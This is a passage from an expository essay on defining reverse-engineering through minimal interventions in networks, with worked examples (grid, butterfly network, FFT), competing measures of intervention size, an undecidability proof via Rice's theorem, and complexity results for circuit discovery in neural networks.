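Gurushankar and Grover apply the definition to three small networks. The simplest is an *N* × *N* grid of nodes labeled (*i*, *j*), where *i* and *j* run from 0 to *N* − 1. A message enters at corner (0, 0), travels along the diagonal and leaves at the opposite corner. Each node has one target, which is to make the message leave there instead.

In a grid with *N* = 10 and the target (7, 3), the message travels along the diagonal and passes through (3, 3). From there it can reach the target through (4, 3), (5, 3) and (6, 3) if each of these nodes and the target gets a new rule, "copy the symbol from the previous node". These four interventions are the minimum, because nodes off the diagonal don't pass the message on unless someone changes them, and every route to (7, 3) includes at least four such nodes.

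In general, the answer is |*i* − *j*|. Gurushankar and Grover also give this number, but they list one more node because they include the one on the diagonal, here (3, 3). Under Definition 1 that node needs no change, because it already stores the message and its neighbours can read it. In the model that Venkatesh and colleagues used, it would need a new rule if it had been sending the message only along the diagonal. Both counts also assume a single-symbol message. An intervention lasts for one time step, so a message of five symbols would take five times as many interventions.

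The program can be very short and needs no oracle queries. It compares *i* with *j*, lowers the larger number by one, and repeats this until they are equal, recording each node it leaves. If it has recorded more than *L* nodes, it answers "no solution", which is correct for (7, 3) when *L* is 3.

A stored table of answers would be far longer. For a grid with *N* = 1,000, it would have a million entries containing about 333 million node names in total. The program for that grid differs from the small grid's only in the value of *L*, which takes at most ten bits.

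Gurushankar and Grover state that *M* is O(log *N*), meaning it grows no faster than the logarithm of *N*. They base this on the memory the program needs to hold the two coordinates while it runs, but Definition 4 limits the length of the program. The claim holds for both measures here because they grow at a similar rate. In general, though, a short program can need a great deal of memory.

### The butterfly network

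The second network is a standard example from network coding, the study of how nodes can combine messages to make better use of limited links. Two bits, *a* and *b*, start at different nodes, and two output nodes must each receive both. The first output gets *a* over a link at the top, and the second gets *b* over a link at the bottom. The first output's *b* and the second output's *a* have to share a link in the middle, which can carry only one bit.

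The solution is to send *a* XOR *b* over the middle link. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the middle link carries 1. The first output XORs this with its own bit, *a*, and gets 1 XOR 1 = 0, which is *b*. The second output XORs it with its own bit, *b*, and gets 0 XOR 1 = 1, which is *a*.

The three targets are changing only what the first output indicates, changing only what the second indicates, and changing both. One intervention is enough for each.

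| Link that now always carries 0 | First output reports | Second output reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| Top | 0, *a* XOR *b* | *a*, *b* |
| Bottom | *a*, *b* | *a* XOR *b*, 0 |
| Middle | *a*, *a* | *b*, *b* |

Gurushankar and Grover describe these as interventions on links, although their own Definition 3 allows changes only to nodes. The example still works if each link has a relay node. Venkatesh and colleagues draw the network this way, with several time steps between the source and the output. The relay matters because the node where *a* starts also feeds the middle link. Changing the rule there would send the wrong bit both ways and change both outputs.

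This is a weak test of understanding. The first output could be any of 255 other functions of *a* and *b*, and all of them meet the first target, so any new rule for the relay on the top link will do. The program has to identify where to intervene but not how to obtain any particular result. It also has only three answers to give, and a table of three answers is about as short as any rule that generates them. The limit on *M* therefore doesn't separate a rule from a table in this example, and Gurushankar and Grover set *M* to the length of a program that gives the right answers.

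### The fast Fourier transform

The third network, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), comes closer to showing what the definition is for. A Fourier transform turns *N* numbers into *N* others, for instance the successive values of a sound wave into the strengths of its frequencies. Each output is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by a fixed number. Computing the outputs directly for *N* = 8 takes 64 multiplications. The FFT gets the same result with less work because different outputs share intermediate results. It uses three rounds of eight nodes, and each node combines two values from the round before. Gurushankar and Grover use a version whose numbers can take only finitely many values, but its nodes are connected in the same way.

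The network can be drawn as four columns of eight nodes, with the inputs on the left and the outputs, numbered 0 to 7, on the right. Every node feeds two nodes in the next column, so a change to one node spreads to twice as many nodes with each step. Changing a node *k* steps before the outputs therefore changes 2*ᵏ* outputs. The change can't die out on the way, because the later nodes only multiply the altered value by nonzero numbers and add something to it.

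| Steps before the output | Outputs that one intervention changes | Number of possible sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any single output | 8 |
| 1 | 0 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 6, or 3 and 7 | 4 |
| 2 | All the even-numbered or all the odd-numbered outputs | 2 |
| 3 | All eight | 1 |

Each target in this example is a set of outputs that should change while the rest stay the same. With eight outputs, there are 255 such sets. Only 15 of them are achievable with a single intervention, so if *L* is 1, the right answer for the other 240 is "no solution".

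The program that Gurushankar and Grover propose first counts the outputs in the target. If the number is not 1, 2, 4 or 8, which is the case for 148 sets, it returns "no solution". Otherwise it starts at one of the outputs and goes back one step if the target has two outputs, two steps if it has four, and three if it has eight. It then uses its single oracle query to check whether a change at that node produces the target.

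For outputs 1 and 5, the program goes back one step from output 1 to a node that feeds both. The oracle confirms this, and the program returns the node. For outputs 0 and 1, the program goes back one step from output 0 to a node that feeds 0 and 4. The oracle rejects this node, and the program correctly returns "no solution". The program needs the query to reject 92 sets that have the right size but the wrong members.

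The program could also work without the oracle. The table shows that the outputs in a reachable pair always differ by 4, and those in a reachable group of four by multiples of 2. In general, a set of *B* outputs is reachable if *B* is a power of two and all the output numbers leave the same remainder when divided by *N*/*B*. One more line of code could check this and reduce *Q* from 1 to 0. A researcher who knows a little more about the network can therefore skip an experiment that would otherwise be needed to fill a gap in the summary.

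The advantage over a table grows quickly with *N*. An FFT with 1,024 inputs has 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 possible targets, far too many to list. A more sensible table would contain only the 2,047 sets that one intervention can produce and answer "no solution" to everything else. The rule is shorter even than that, and it hardly changes as the network grows. (Gurushankar and Grover put *M* at O(*N*), which again seems to refer to memory, since the program needs *N* bits just to hold the list of outputs in the target.)

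The problem is easy because only one intervention is allowed. Suppose instead that *L* is 2 and the target is to change every output except output 0. Two interventions are enough. The first adds 1 to the first input, which enters every output's sum multiplied by 1, so all eight outputs rise by exactly 1. The second subtracts 1 at output 0. Building the target from the sets in the table would take three interventions: one for the odd-numbered outputs, one for outputs 2 and 6, and one for output 4. A program for *L* = 2 would have to find cancellations like the one at output 0, and stepping back from the outputs will not reveal them.

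## How is the size of an intervention measured?

Under the 2021 definition, only the number of interventions matters, and each counts the same. A program that overlooks the cancellation in the FFT example therefore fails, because it will propose three interventions where two are enough.

Gurushankar and Grover want to keep the number small, both to limit surgery and to stop an agent from replacing the whole system, but neither reason quite fits the count they chose.

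The definition measures the size of an intervention by counting combinations of site and time step. In a network with loops, where signals keep returning to the same nodes, holding one node at 0 for 1,000 steps counts as 1,000 interventions, the same as holding 1,000 nodes at 0 for one step. Surgery is a reason to count only sites, because a surgeon would need just one implant to hold one node at 0 for all 1,000 steps.

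Counting interventions doesn't fully rule out replacement either, because one intervention can install a rule of any complexity. If a single output node reads all the inputs directly, the agent can produce any behaviour by giving that node a new rule, without knowing anything about the other nodes.

### How long a change lasts

Biologists who want to turn one type of cell into another can change many genes briefly or a few for longer. In *Target Control of Asynchronous Boolean Networks*, Su and Pang (2021) model genes as nodes that are on or off, and look for changes that bring a network from any starting state to a chosen stable pattern of activity.

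One of Su and Pang's examples has three genes. Genes 1 and 2 copy each other, and gene 3 stays on only while gene 2 is on. To turn all three off for good, one can switch off genes 1 and 2 once, or hold gene 1 off until the others turn off. The first plan involves two genes and the second only one. In their model, one randomly chosen gene updates at a time. If all the genes update at every tick, as nodes do in the 2021 definition, holding gene 1 off for two ticks is enough, so both plans take two interventions.

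The gap can be much wider in realistic models. In *A Dynamics-based Approach for the Target Control of Boolean Networks*, Su and Pang (2020) tried to reach one target in a 35-node model of bladder cancer. They needed to set 14 nodes if they could do so only for an instant, but two if they could hold them. In a 53-node model of the MAPK signalling pathway, the numbers were 24 and four. These are the smallest sets they found, and smaller ones may exist. A permanent change can require more nodes than a temporary one. In a model of mouse stem cells, one node was enough for a temporary change, but a permanent change took two because the target pattern had to remain stable while the change was in force. Su and Pang also favour temporary changes because permanent ones might have unforeseen consequences.

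### Minimum, inclusion-minimal and quasi-minimal sets

"Minimal" can mean several things even when everyone counts the same units. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a network of six nodes and two on-off inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*. Node 1 sends *x₂*, nodes 2 and 3 both send *x₁*, nodes 4 and 5 both send *x₁* XOR *x₂*, and node 6 always sends 0. The output is the XOR of all six signals. Identical signals cancel in pairs, so the output is *x₂*.

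Suppose someone wants to keep only some of the nodes and still get *x₂*.

| A working set is | if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing at least one known node breaks it | all six nodes |
| locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
| inclusion-minimal | removing any node or group of nodes breaks it | nodes 2 and 4 |
| minimum | no working set has fewer nodes | node 1 |

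The set of nodes 1, 2 and 3 is not minimal, because nodes 2 and 3 cancel each other and both can be removed without harming the output. A simple search that removes one node at a time misses this, because removing either node 2 or node 3 alone spoils the output. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search always ends at an inclusion-minimal set if the test of success is monotonic, meaning that adding nodes to a working set never breaks it.

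Sets of interventions don't have this property. If the goal is to change all eight FFT outputs, adding 1 to the first input achieves it, but also subtracting 1 at output 0 cancels the change there. The FFT also shows why inclusion-minimality may not be enough. None of the three interventions in the larger set can be dropped, since each changes outputs that the others don't, but a different set of two achieves the same result.

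Quasi-minimality is the weakest of these conditions. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proposes it for circuits in neural networks because quasi-minimal sets are much easier to find. It guarantees that one known node in the set is necessary, but any number of the others may be superfluous. Such a set can be useful to someone who wants to disable a circuit. Quasi-minimality would be a poor test of understanding, though, because a person who replaced an entire system would pass as long as restoring one of the old nodes spoiled the result.

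### Five measures of one change

A corridor has a motion sensor at each end. A hub node sends 1 when either sensor detects someone. Three other nodes copy this signal and switch on a left lamp, a right lamp and a burglar alarm. The owner wants both lamps to stay off and hasn't mentioned the alarm. An electrician could hold either the hub or the two lamp nodes at 0.

| Measure | Hub | Two lamp nodes |
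|---|---|---|
| Nodes changed | 1 | 2 |
| Links to cut for the same effect | 2 | 2 |
| Rows changed in the nodes' rules | 3 | 2 |
| Cost, if the hub costs 5 to reach and each lamp node 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Combinations of sensor readings for which the alarm now fails | 3 of 4 | none |

Three of the four rows in the hub's rule must change from 1 to 0, while only one of the two rows in each lamp node's rule must change. Changing the hub is the smaller intervention by number of nodes, but changing the lamp nodes is smaller by number of rows, cost and damage to the alarm. The two are equal by number of links.

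The owner can exclude the hub by making a working alarm part of the target. But that treats damage as either acceptable or not, so the owner can't ask the electrician to make one more intervention only if it preserves enough of the alarm's behaviour.

A weighted sum would allow such trade-offs. Each possible intervention gets a weight, perhaps with a penalty for side effects, and the aim is to minimize the total. The original count is the special case in which every weight is 1. Gurushankar and Grover accept that their model might need something like this, because some sites are harder to operate on than others, an implant may not land near a suitable neuron, and neurons differ in how strongly they affect the network.

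### The magnitude of a change

The parameters of an artificial neural network are numbers called weights, so one can also measure how much each weight changes. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, do this to repair networks that are known to misclassify certain inputs. They want the total change to be small so that the network's outputs for other inputs stay much the same.

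Their toy network gives one input the wrong label. Changing a single weight from 1 to −1.21 corrects it, a change of 2.21. Changing two weights, one from 0.01 to 0 and another from −1 to 1.1, also corrects it, for a total change of 2.11. The first repair is therefore smaller if size is the number of weights changed, and the second is smaller if size is the total magnitude of the changes. Magnitude is an imperfect guide to side effects, however. For this input, the change of 0.01 takes a later node from 10 to 0.

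The magnitudes of several changes can also be combined in more than one way, and the choice can affect which intervention is smaller. Suppose a node receives the signals 3 and 4, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results, and the sum has to rise by 5. Raising the second weight by 1.25 achieves this, and so does raising the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Changing one weight is the smaller intervention if we add the changes (1.25 against 1.4), but changing both is smaller if we take the square root of the sum of their squares (1 against 1.25).

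*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) uses the second measure. It derives an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer of a network that gives chosen inputs new outputs and preserves the outputs for other listed inputs. The formula assumes that it is possible to work backwards from the desired outputs to the signals the layer would have to send. For one node and one input, it gives the answer above, in which each weight changes in proportion to the signal it multiplies.

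An edit can change every weight in a layer and still be short to describe. Evans and Tanner show that if only a few inputs need new outputs, the smallest edit has low rank, meaning it combines only a few simple patterns. For example, if one input needs a new output, the smallest edit to a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights may change all million entries. But each change is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so 2,000 numbers describe the whole edit.

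Description length is another measure of size, and the 2021 definition already limits it indirectly. If a program of *M* bits produces the interventions from a target's label without querying the oracle, the program and label together describe those interventions. So an agent can't install an enormous, patternless rule at a single node unless *M* is large enough for the program to encode it.

Control engineers have found that controlling a network through the fewest possible nodes can require enormous effort. They call a node that receives an outside signal a driver node, and they measure effort as control energy, the square of the signal added up over time. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) treats finding the smallest number of driver nodes as only the first step and the effort required as an equally important question.

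Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, found that the energy needed to control a network is often prohibitive. It grows exponentially with the length of the chain of nodes that a driver must influence. Adding a second driver near the middle of a simple chain cut the energy by nearly seven orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues could not in practice control 15 of 18 real-world networks with the theoretical minimum number of drivers. *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018) cites the general pattern that the expected energy falls exponentially with the number of drivers and rises exponentially with the number of nodes whose final state one prescribes.

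These results are about linear models and signals that push a network into a particular state, whereas the 2021 definition is about new rules for nodes. They still show what the definition leaves out by giving an intervention that sets one node a size of one, however extreme the value.

### Splitting and merging nodes

All these counts depend on how one divides the network into nodes. In a LessWrong post about standards for evaluating circuits in neural networks, Niels and Iván describe a network in which node A performs a task perfectly alone. Two other nodes always send −1 and +1, which cancel when the output node adds all three signals. Under the standard they criticise, a node is necessary if removing it ever makes a difference. Removing only one of the constant nodes ruins the output, so all three nodes count as necessary.

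If we draw the two constant nodes as one node that always sends 0, removing it makes no difference, so the circuit is no longer minimal, even though the computation hasn't changed. The circuit also isn't minimal in a finer drawing where the constant nodes are separate but an extra node adds their signals before passing them on, because we can remove that extra node without harm.

Niels and Iván's remedy is to test every group of nodes as well as every single node. This works for their example because removing both constants together is harmless however one draws them. But the number of interventions still depends on how the diagram is drawn. If the electrician's diagram shows the two lamp nodes as one lighting unit, switching off the lamps takes one intervention, the same as switching them off at the hub. If it shows the whole corridor as one node, every change takes one intervention.

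Hadad and colleagues let the user choose how large a unit counts as one node. In their experiments, they used single neurons as the nodes of a network that reads handwritten digits. In three other image networks, the nodes were filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. One of their methods found circuits averaging about 16 neurons for the digits and about 19 filters for a set of everyday images. We can't tell from these counts which network does its job more simply, because a neuron and a filter are units of different sizes.

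Anyone who claims to have reverse-engineered a system must therefore state the grain along with *H*, *L*, *M* and *Q*. For a brain, the choice of grain may follow from the available tools. If an electrode stimulates thousands of neurons at once, counting them separately makes little sense.

### Ties and near misses

Several sets of interventions can be equally small. In the 10 × 10 grid from the previous section, 16 routes lead from the diagonal to node (7, 3) in four steps, and the program may return any of them.

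Su and Pang found interventions of equal size that produce the same cell type in an 11-node model of how blood cells develop. Three sets of three temporary changes produce granulocytes, a type of white blood cell. All three sets switch on C/EBPα and PU1, and they differ only in the third gene. Five pairs of changes produce megakaryocytes, which make platelets. One pair switches GATA1 on and EKLF off, and another switches Fli1 on and PU1 off, so the two have no gene in common.

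Knowing one of these pairs is enough to give a correct answer under the 2021 definition, but someone who knows all five understands more about the network and has alternatives if a gene turns out to be hard to manipulate. For neural networks, Adolfi and colleagues use the term "necessary circuits" for the units that all minimal circuits for a behaviour share. Similarly, C/EBPα and PU1 are in all three sets for granulocytes, while the five pairs for megakaryocytes have no gene in common.

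Gurushankar and Grover suggest that one could also accept approximately minimal interventions. This might mean allowing at most a fixed number of interventions above the minimum, or at most a fixed multiple of it. Allowing one extra intervention would mean accepting the FFT program that proposes three instead of two, even though its author missed the cancellation.

To check that a set is nearly minimal, one needs a lower bound on the size of the minimum. Hadad and colleagues compute one for circuits. If removing a certain group of nodes always breaks the behaviour, every working circuit must contain at least one node from that group. They find many such groups, then compute the smallest set that includes a node from each. No working circuit can be smaller than this set. In some of their experiments, a simple search found circuits of exactly this size, which proves that those circuits were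 as small as possible. The method requires a monotonic test of success, so it doesn't carry over directly to interventions that can cancel one another.

### Changing the input instead

Researchers often explain a model's decision by looking for a minimal change to the input, rather than to the model, that would alter the decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call this the "minimum change required". They imagine a journal that uses a machine-learning system to reject papers. When an author asks why a paper was rejected, the editor replies that it would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. Formally, the input is a list of on-off features, and the question is whether flipping at most *k* of them would change the output.

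The minimum change required, as Barceló and colleagues define it, resembles the 2021 definition but depends only on the system's input-output behaviour. In both stairwell networks from the first section, flipping either switch always changes the lamp, so the minimum change required is one for every setting of the switches. The networks differ in how many interventions on the mechanism are needed, since the owner's request took one in A and two in B. A lookup table is enough to find the minimum change required for any input, but it doesn't show which node to change.

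Changing a paper and changing the journal's system also serve different people. Someone whose paper is rejected can revise the paper but not the system, and the revision affects one decision. A new rule in the system could affect every submitted paper. The size of a change is also still hard to measure, because a better motivation might count as one feature and two deleted formulas as two, regardless of how much work each takes.

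### When a diffuse treatment is better

Gurushankar and Grover concede that the smallest intervention may not be the best treatment. A non-invasive treatment that affects a wide area of the brain could be thousands of times larger by their measure, but it might still be preferable to a precise implant, since implants can cause infections and may need to be removed.

Measuring size as harm to the patient would suit a clinic, but it would tie understanding to the state of medical technology. If a new device made diffuse stimulation perfectly safe, the best treatment for some disorder might change. A neuroscientist whose summary still named the old implant would then no longer count as having reverse-engineered the circuit, although neither the circuit nor the neuroscientist's knowledge of it had changed. A doctor might also discover a good diffuse treatment by trial and error, with hardly any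 idea of how the circuit works.

The smallest intervention on a circuit can differ from the best one for a patient, and only the first has much to do with how the circuit works. Finding the smallest intervention under a fixed measure can still be good evidence of understanding, because it requires knowing which changes would work and that no smaller change would. But the choice of measure is partly arbitrary, and a person might memorise the answers for one measure without being able to adapt them to another.

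A more demanding test would give the program a target and a weight for each intervention, and require the set of interventions that reaches the target with the lowest total weight. An electrician who understands the corridor can easily pass by holding the hub at 0 if that has the lower weight and the alarm doesn't matter, and otherwise holding the two lamp nodes. A surgeon who understood a brain circuit equally well could say which sites to use today and which to use once a new device made others easier to reach.

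## Can the requirement be met for every system?

The grid and the FFT are so regular that a few lines of code can find the right intervention. Gurushankar and Grover prove that if nodes can store infinitely many different symbols, no program can write a correct summary of every system from its source code. If nodes can store only finitely many, such a program exists, but it can take far too long to be useful.

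### Rice's theorem

The proof relies on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 about what one program can determine about another. A Turing machine accepts an input if it stops in an accepting state. Otherwise, it stops in a rejecting state or runs forever. The machine's language is the set of inputs it accepts.

Rice's theorem concerns questions about a machine's language, such as "Does it accept the word *lamp* and nothing else?" or "Does it accept anything at all?" No program can answer such a question correctly for every Turing machine unless the question is trivial, meaning that it has the same answer for all machines.

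The theorem follows from Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose someone had a checker for the question about *lamp* and wanted to know whether a program P stops on an input *x*. They could write a new program that first runs P on *x*, ignores the result, and then accepts its own input only if it is the word *lamp*. The new program accepts only *lamp* if P stops, and accepts nothing if P runs forever, because it never gets past its first step. Running the checker on the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops. Since no program can do this in general, the checker can't exist.

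Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, and so are the targets in the 2021 definition. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, which anyone can answer by counting.

### How much can a network compute?

To apply the theorem, Gurushankar and Grover first have to establish which of their networks can do everything a Turing machine can. This depends on the alphabet, the set of symbols that nodes can store.

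With a finite alphabet, the whole network has only finitely many states. Twenty on-off nodes, for example, have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. The next state depends only on the current one and the incoming symbols. Computer scientists call such a device a finite automaton. Its limited memory can't track an unlimited number of open brackets, so it can't check whether the brackets match in texts of every length. Gurushankar and Grover also show how to build any finite automaton as a network of this kind, using one node for each state of the automaton. The node for the current state stores the latest input symbol, and the other nodes are blank.

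With an infinite alphabet, such as the set of all fractions, a single node can hold a record of any length. For instance, it can store the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 as the number 0.1011. To add another 1 at the front, the node divides by 10 and adds 0.1, which gives 0.11011. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had already proved that neural networks that work with fractions can simulate any Turing machine. Gurushankar and Grover's networks can simulate those neural networks, so they can simulate any Turing machine too. A Turing machine can in turn simulate the networks, provided that every node's rule is computable, meaning that some program can carry it out. (If a node could follow an uncomputable rule, the network could do things that no Turing machine can, but the proof doesn't need this case.)

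### The proof

Now suppose that some program, the agent, could reverse-engineer every network with an infinite alphabet and computable rules. Choose a target class that some Turing machines' behaviour belongs to and others' doesn't. The agent would then make it possible to answer a question that Rice's theorem rules out:

1. Take any Turing machine and build a network that behaves the same way.
2. Give the network's source code to the agent, which writes a summary.
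3. Run the summary on the label of the target class.
4. If the summary returns the empty set of interventions, the machine's behaviour already belongs to the class. If it returns one or more interventions, or "no solution", the behaviour doesn't belong to it.

These steps would decide whether each Turing machine's behaviour belongs to the class. No program can do that for every machine, so the agent can't exist. The argument works for every *L*, including 0, and for summaries of any length (*M* = ∞), but it assumes that the summary makes no oracle queries (*Q* = 0).

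### What the proof depends on

The proof uses only the agent's ability to recognise that a system needs no interventions, so it applies however good the agent is at finding interventions when some are needed. No program can always tell whether a system already behaves as desired, and this limit would affect almost any test of understanding that refers to behaviour.

Gurushankar and Grover confirm this in an appendix with two definitions that don't involve interventions. One requires an agent to tell whether a given node ever stores anything other than 0. For a network whose output node becomes nonzero only when a certain Turing machine accepts, this means determining whether the machine accepts any input.

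Under the other definition, the agent must be able to tell whether a system's output always stays within a factor *k* of a given function *f*. The proof uses a network that simulates a Turing machine. The network outputs a value that is too large if the machine accepts, and the value of *f* otherwise. As printed, the network outputs nothing until the machine halts, which may never happen. One can repair the proof with a network that runs the machine on more inputs, and for more steps, as the network's own input gets longer.

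Gurushankar and Grover conclude that undecidability is not an artifact of their definition. They are right, but this means the theorem reveals little about minimal interventions in particular. Testing understanding by input-output fidelity would face the same obstacle.

The restriction to *Q* = 0 matters because, if the summary can query the oracle, whoever runs it in step 3 has to answer its queries. One query could be whether the unaltered system already meets the target, which is the question the procedure is supposed to settle. If *L* = 0 and *Q* = 1, a single short summary works for every system. It submits the empty set to the oracle, returns the empty set if the oracle accepts it, and otherwise returns "no solution". For larger *L* this method is not enough, because an infinite alphabet gives each node infinitely many possible rules and no fixed number of queries can cover them all.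 A universal agent seems unlikely in this case too, but the published theorem doesn't rule it out.

The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular system is impossible to reverse-engineer. For one system and a finite list of targets, a correct table of answers always exists, and someone may well find it or a shorter rule that generates it. But no single method can succeed on every system. Similarly, Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program works. The reverse-engineering theorem covers agents that are Turing machines, so it limits human agents only if a computer could in principle simulate their reasoning.

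Finally, no brain or computer can store a number with unlimited digits. Gurushankar and Grover acknowledge that with a finite alphabet, their problems become decidable and their model of the brain is no longer as powerful as a Turing machine. They leave open how the difficulty of reverse engineering grows with the size of the system, which matters more in practice.

### Trying every combination

An agent can try every intervention in a finite network that runs for a fixed number of steps. For example, a network of 20 on-off nodes that each read two symbols has 60 places to intervene if it runs for three steps. Each place has 15 alternative rules, so there are 60 × 15 = 900 single interventions. There are 1,770 pairs of places and 15 × 15 = 225 ways to change each pair, which makes 398,250 double interventions.

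Each candidate also has to produce the right output for every input. The last column assumes ten on-off inputs, which have 1,024 combinations, and a computer that can test a million combinations per second.

| Interventions | Possible sets | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1 second |
| 2 | 398,250 | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 115,492,500 | 33 hours |
| 4 | 24.7 billion | 293 days |
| 5 | 4.1 trillion | 135 years |

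A program could run much faster than this by dropping most candidates after a few inputs. But each additional intervention still multiplies the number of sets by more than 150, and each additional input doubles the number of combinations.

The 2021 definition allows such a search because it sets no limit on running time. A description of this network needs only 280 bits, with four bits for each node's rule and five for each of the two signals the node reads. Given enough time, a program with room for those 280 bits and a simple search routine could find every answer without querying the oracle. Gurushankar and Grover mention that one could limit computation instead of memory, and the results below matter mainly under such a limit.

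### Hard problems in finite systems

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which one can do the same for a proof of "no". A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven.

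Deciding whether any intervention is needed is already hard in this sense. Suppose the target is for a network of on-off nodes to always output 0. The empty set of interventions is the right answer only if no input makes the output 1. An input that does can be checked quickly, but there may be no quick way to prove that none exists. This problem is coNP-complete, which makes it the finite counterpart of the problem in the 2021 proof.

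*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives a related result about a system's inputs rather than its internal nodes. It studies when one can remove a sensor or another input without changing any of the system's decisions. If a compact circuit describes the system, checking this for just one input is coNP-complete, even if the system has only two possible actions.

Simas also shows why checking a sample of inputs isn't enough. A classifier of handwritten digits read 16 blocks of each image, and each block could take four values. Eleven of the blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 test images, but 15 were needed for all 4.3 billion possible combinations of values. Simas didn't have to try every combination because the classifier was a decision tree, whose branches divide the combinations into a manageable number of groups, each with a single prediction.

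### Ablation, clamping and patching

Some researchers expect artificial neural networks to be much easier to reverse-engineer than brains, because they can observe and change every part of a network. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) assumed complete access to a multi-layer perceptron, a network in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. They studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of neurons that can reproduce the network's output on its own. This problem is NP-hard, so full access doesn't make it easy. Access may still help, since a researcher without it would face the same problem with less information.

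Adolfi and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to questions about interventions. Ablation removes neurons, clamping holds them at a fixed value, and patching copies their activity from a run on one input into a run on another. A local version of a question covers only listed inputs, while a global version covers every possible input.

| Question | What the local version asks for | Local version | Global version |
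|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | At most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping | At most *u* neurons that change the output for one input when held at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | At most *k* neurons that give every listed input the output of another input *y* when their activity comes from a run on *y* | NP-complete | NP-hard |
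| Robustness | Whether the output for one input survives the removal of any *k* or fewer neurons from a given group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal patching | A patching set of any size, with one neuron known to be necessary | polynomial time | open |

One can prove that a problem is hard by showing that a fast solution to it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. For clamping, Adolfi and colleagues use the problem of finding a clique, a group in which everyone knows everyone else.

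Suppose we want to know whether five of the 200 guests at a party all know one another. We build a network with one neuron for each guest and one for each pair of guests who know each other. A pair's neuron switches on if both of its guests' neurons are on, and the output switches on if at least ten pairs' neurons are on. At first, every neuron is off. We then look for five neurons that switch on the output when we hold them at 1. Five guests who all know one another form ten pairs, so holding their neurons at 1 switches on the output. No other choice works, because any other group of five or fewer guests forms too few pairs, and holding a pair's neuron at 1 adds only one pair. Finding the right five neurons is therefore as hard as finding the five guests, and there are about 2.5 billion possible groups of five guests.

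This network has only one layer between its guest neurons and its output, so limiting a network's depth doesn't make the problem easy. Limiting the size of the set also helps less than one might hope. Trying every set of *k* neurons in a network of *N* takes roughly *Nᵏ* trials. A better algorithm might have a running time such as 2ᵏ × *N*², where the exponent of *N* doesn't depend on *k*. Assuming FPT ≠ W[1], Adolfi and colleagues prove that no algorithm with this kind of running time exists for ablation, clamping or patching, even if the network's depth, weights and number of outputs are also small. This second unproved conjecture is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for problems with such parameters.

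Approximation doesn't help much either. For all three questions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one whose size is as close to the smallest as the user likes. Algorithms that make random choices or are allowed a few mistakes have similar limits. This weakens the previous section's suggestion that a test of understanding might accept approximately minimal interventions.

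The robustness question is the closest to the answer "no solution" in the 2021 definition, because both require every small set of changes to fail. Adolfi and colleagues found that the question becomes manageable if the group of suspect neurons is small, even when the rest of the network is large. A researcher with good reason to look in one small region can therefore rule out every small ablation there.

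Quasi-minimal patching is easy because it doesn't require a small set. One can list the neurons in any order and patch more and more of them. Patching none doesn't produce the desired output and patching all of them does, so at some point patching one more neuron must produce it. For a network of 1,000 neurons, repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about ten trials, though the patched set might still contain 700 neurons.

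### Does this apply to rewriting nodes?

These questions differ from the one in the 2021 definition. Ablation allows only one change to each neuron, whereas the rule of an on-off node with two inputs can be replaced with any of 15 others. Ablation and clamping also require only that the output change, while the definition requires a whole target behaviour.

The freedom to write new rules makes some problems larger but others trivial. If the goal is to change the output for one input, rewriting the output node always works, so the minimum is never more than one node. Adolfi and colleagues had to exclude output neurons from clamping for a similar reason. In the party network, rewriting the output could switch it on without finding the five guests. The hardness proofs for ablation and clamping therefore don't carry over directly to the 2021 definition. Its finite version is still hard when *Q*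 = 0, because of the problem of recognising a network that always outputs 0.

The definition resembles the global questions more than the local ones, since a target behaviour usually covers every input, and this affects how one can deal with the hardness. The local questions in the table's first three rows are NP-complete, so one can translate them into satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Programs called SAT solvers often handle large formulas well, and engineers use them to repair chip designs. A global question can require a set of neurons that works for every input, and then even checking one candidate set may be hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set that reproduces a network's output on every input is among the hardest problems in a class believed to lie beyond NP.

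### Circuits with guarantees

Two papers from 2026 show what guarantees researchers can get in practice and what those guarantees require. Both are about finding the circuit behind an existing behaviour, not the smallest change that would produce a new one.

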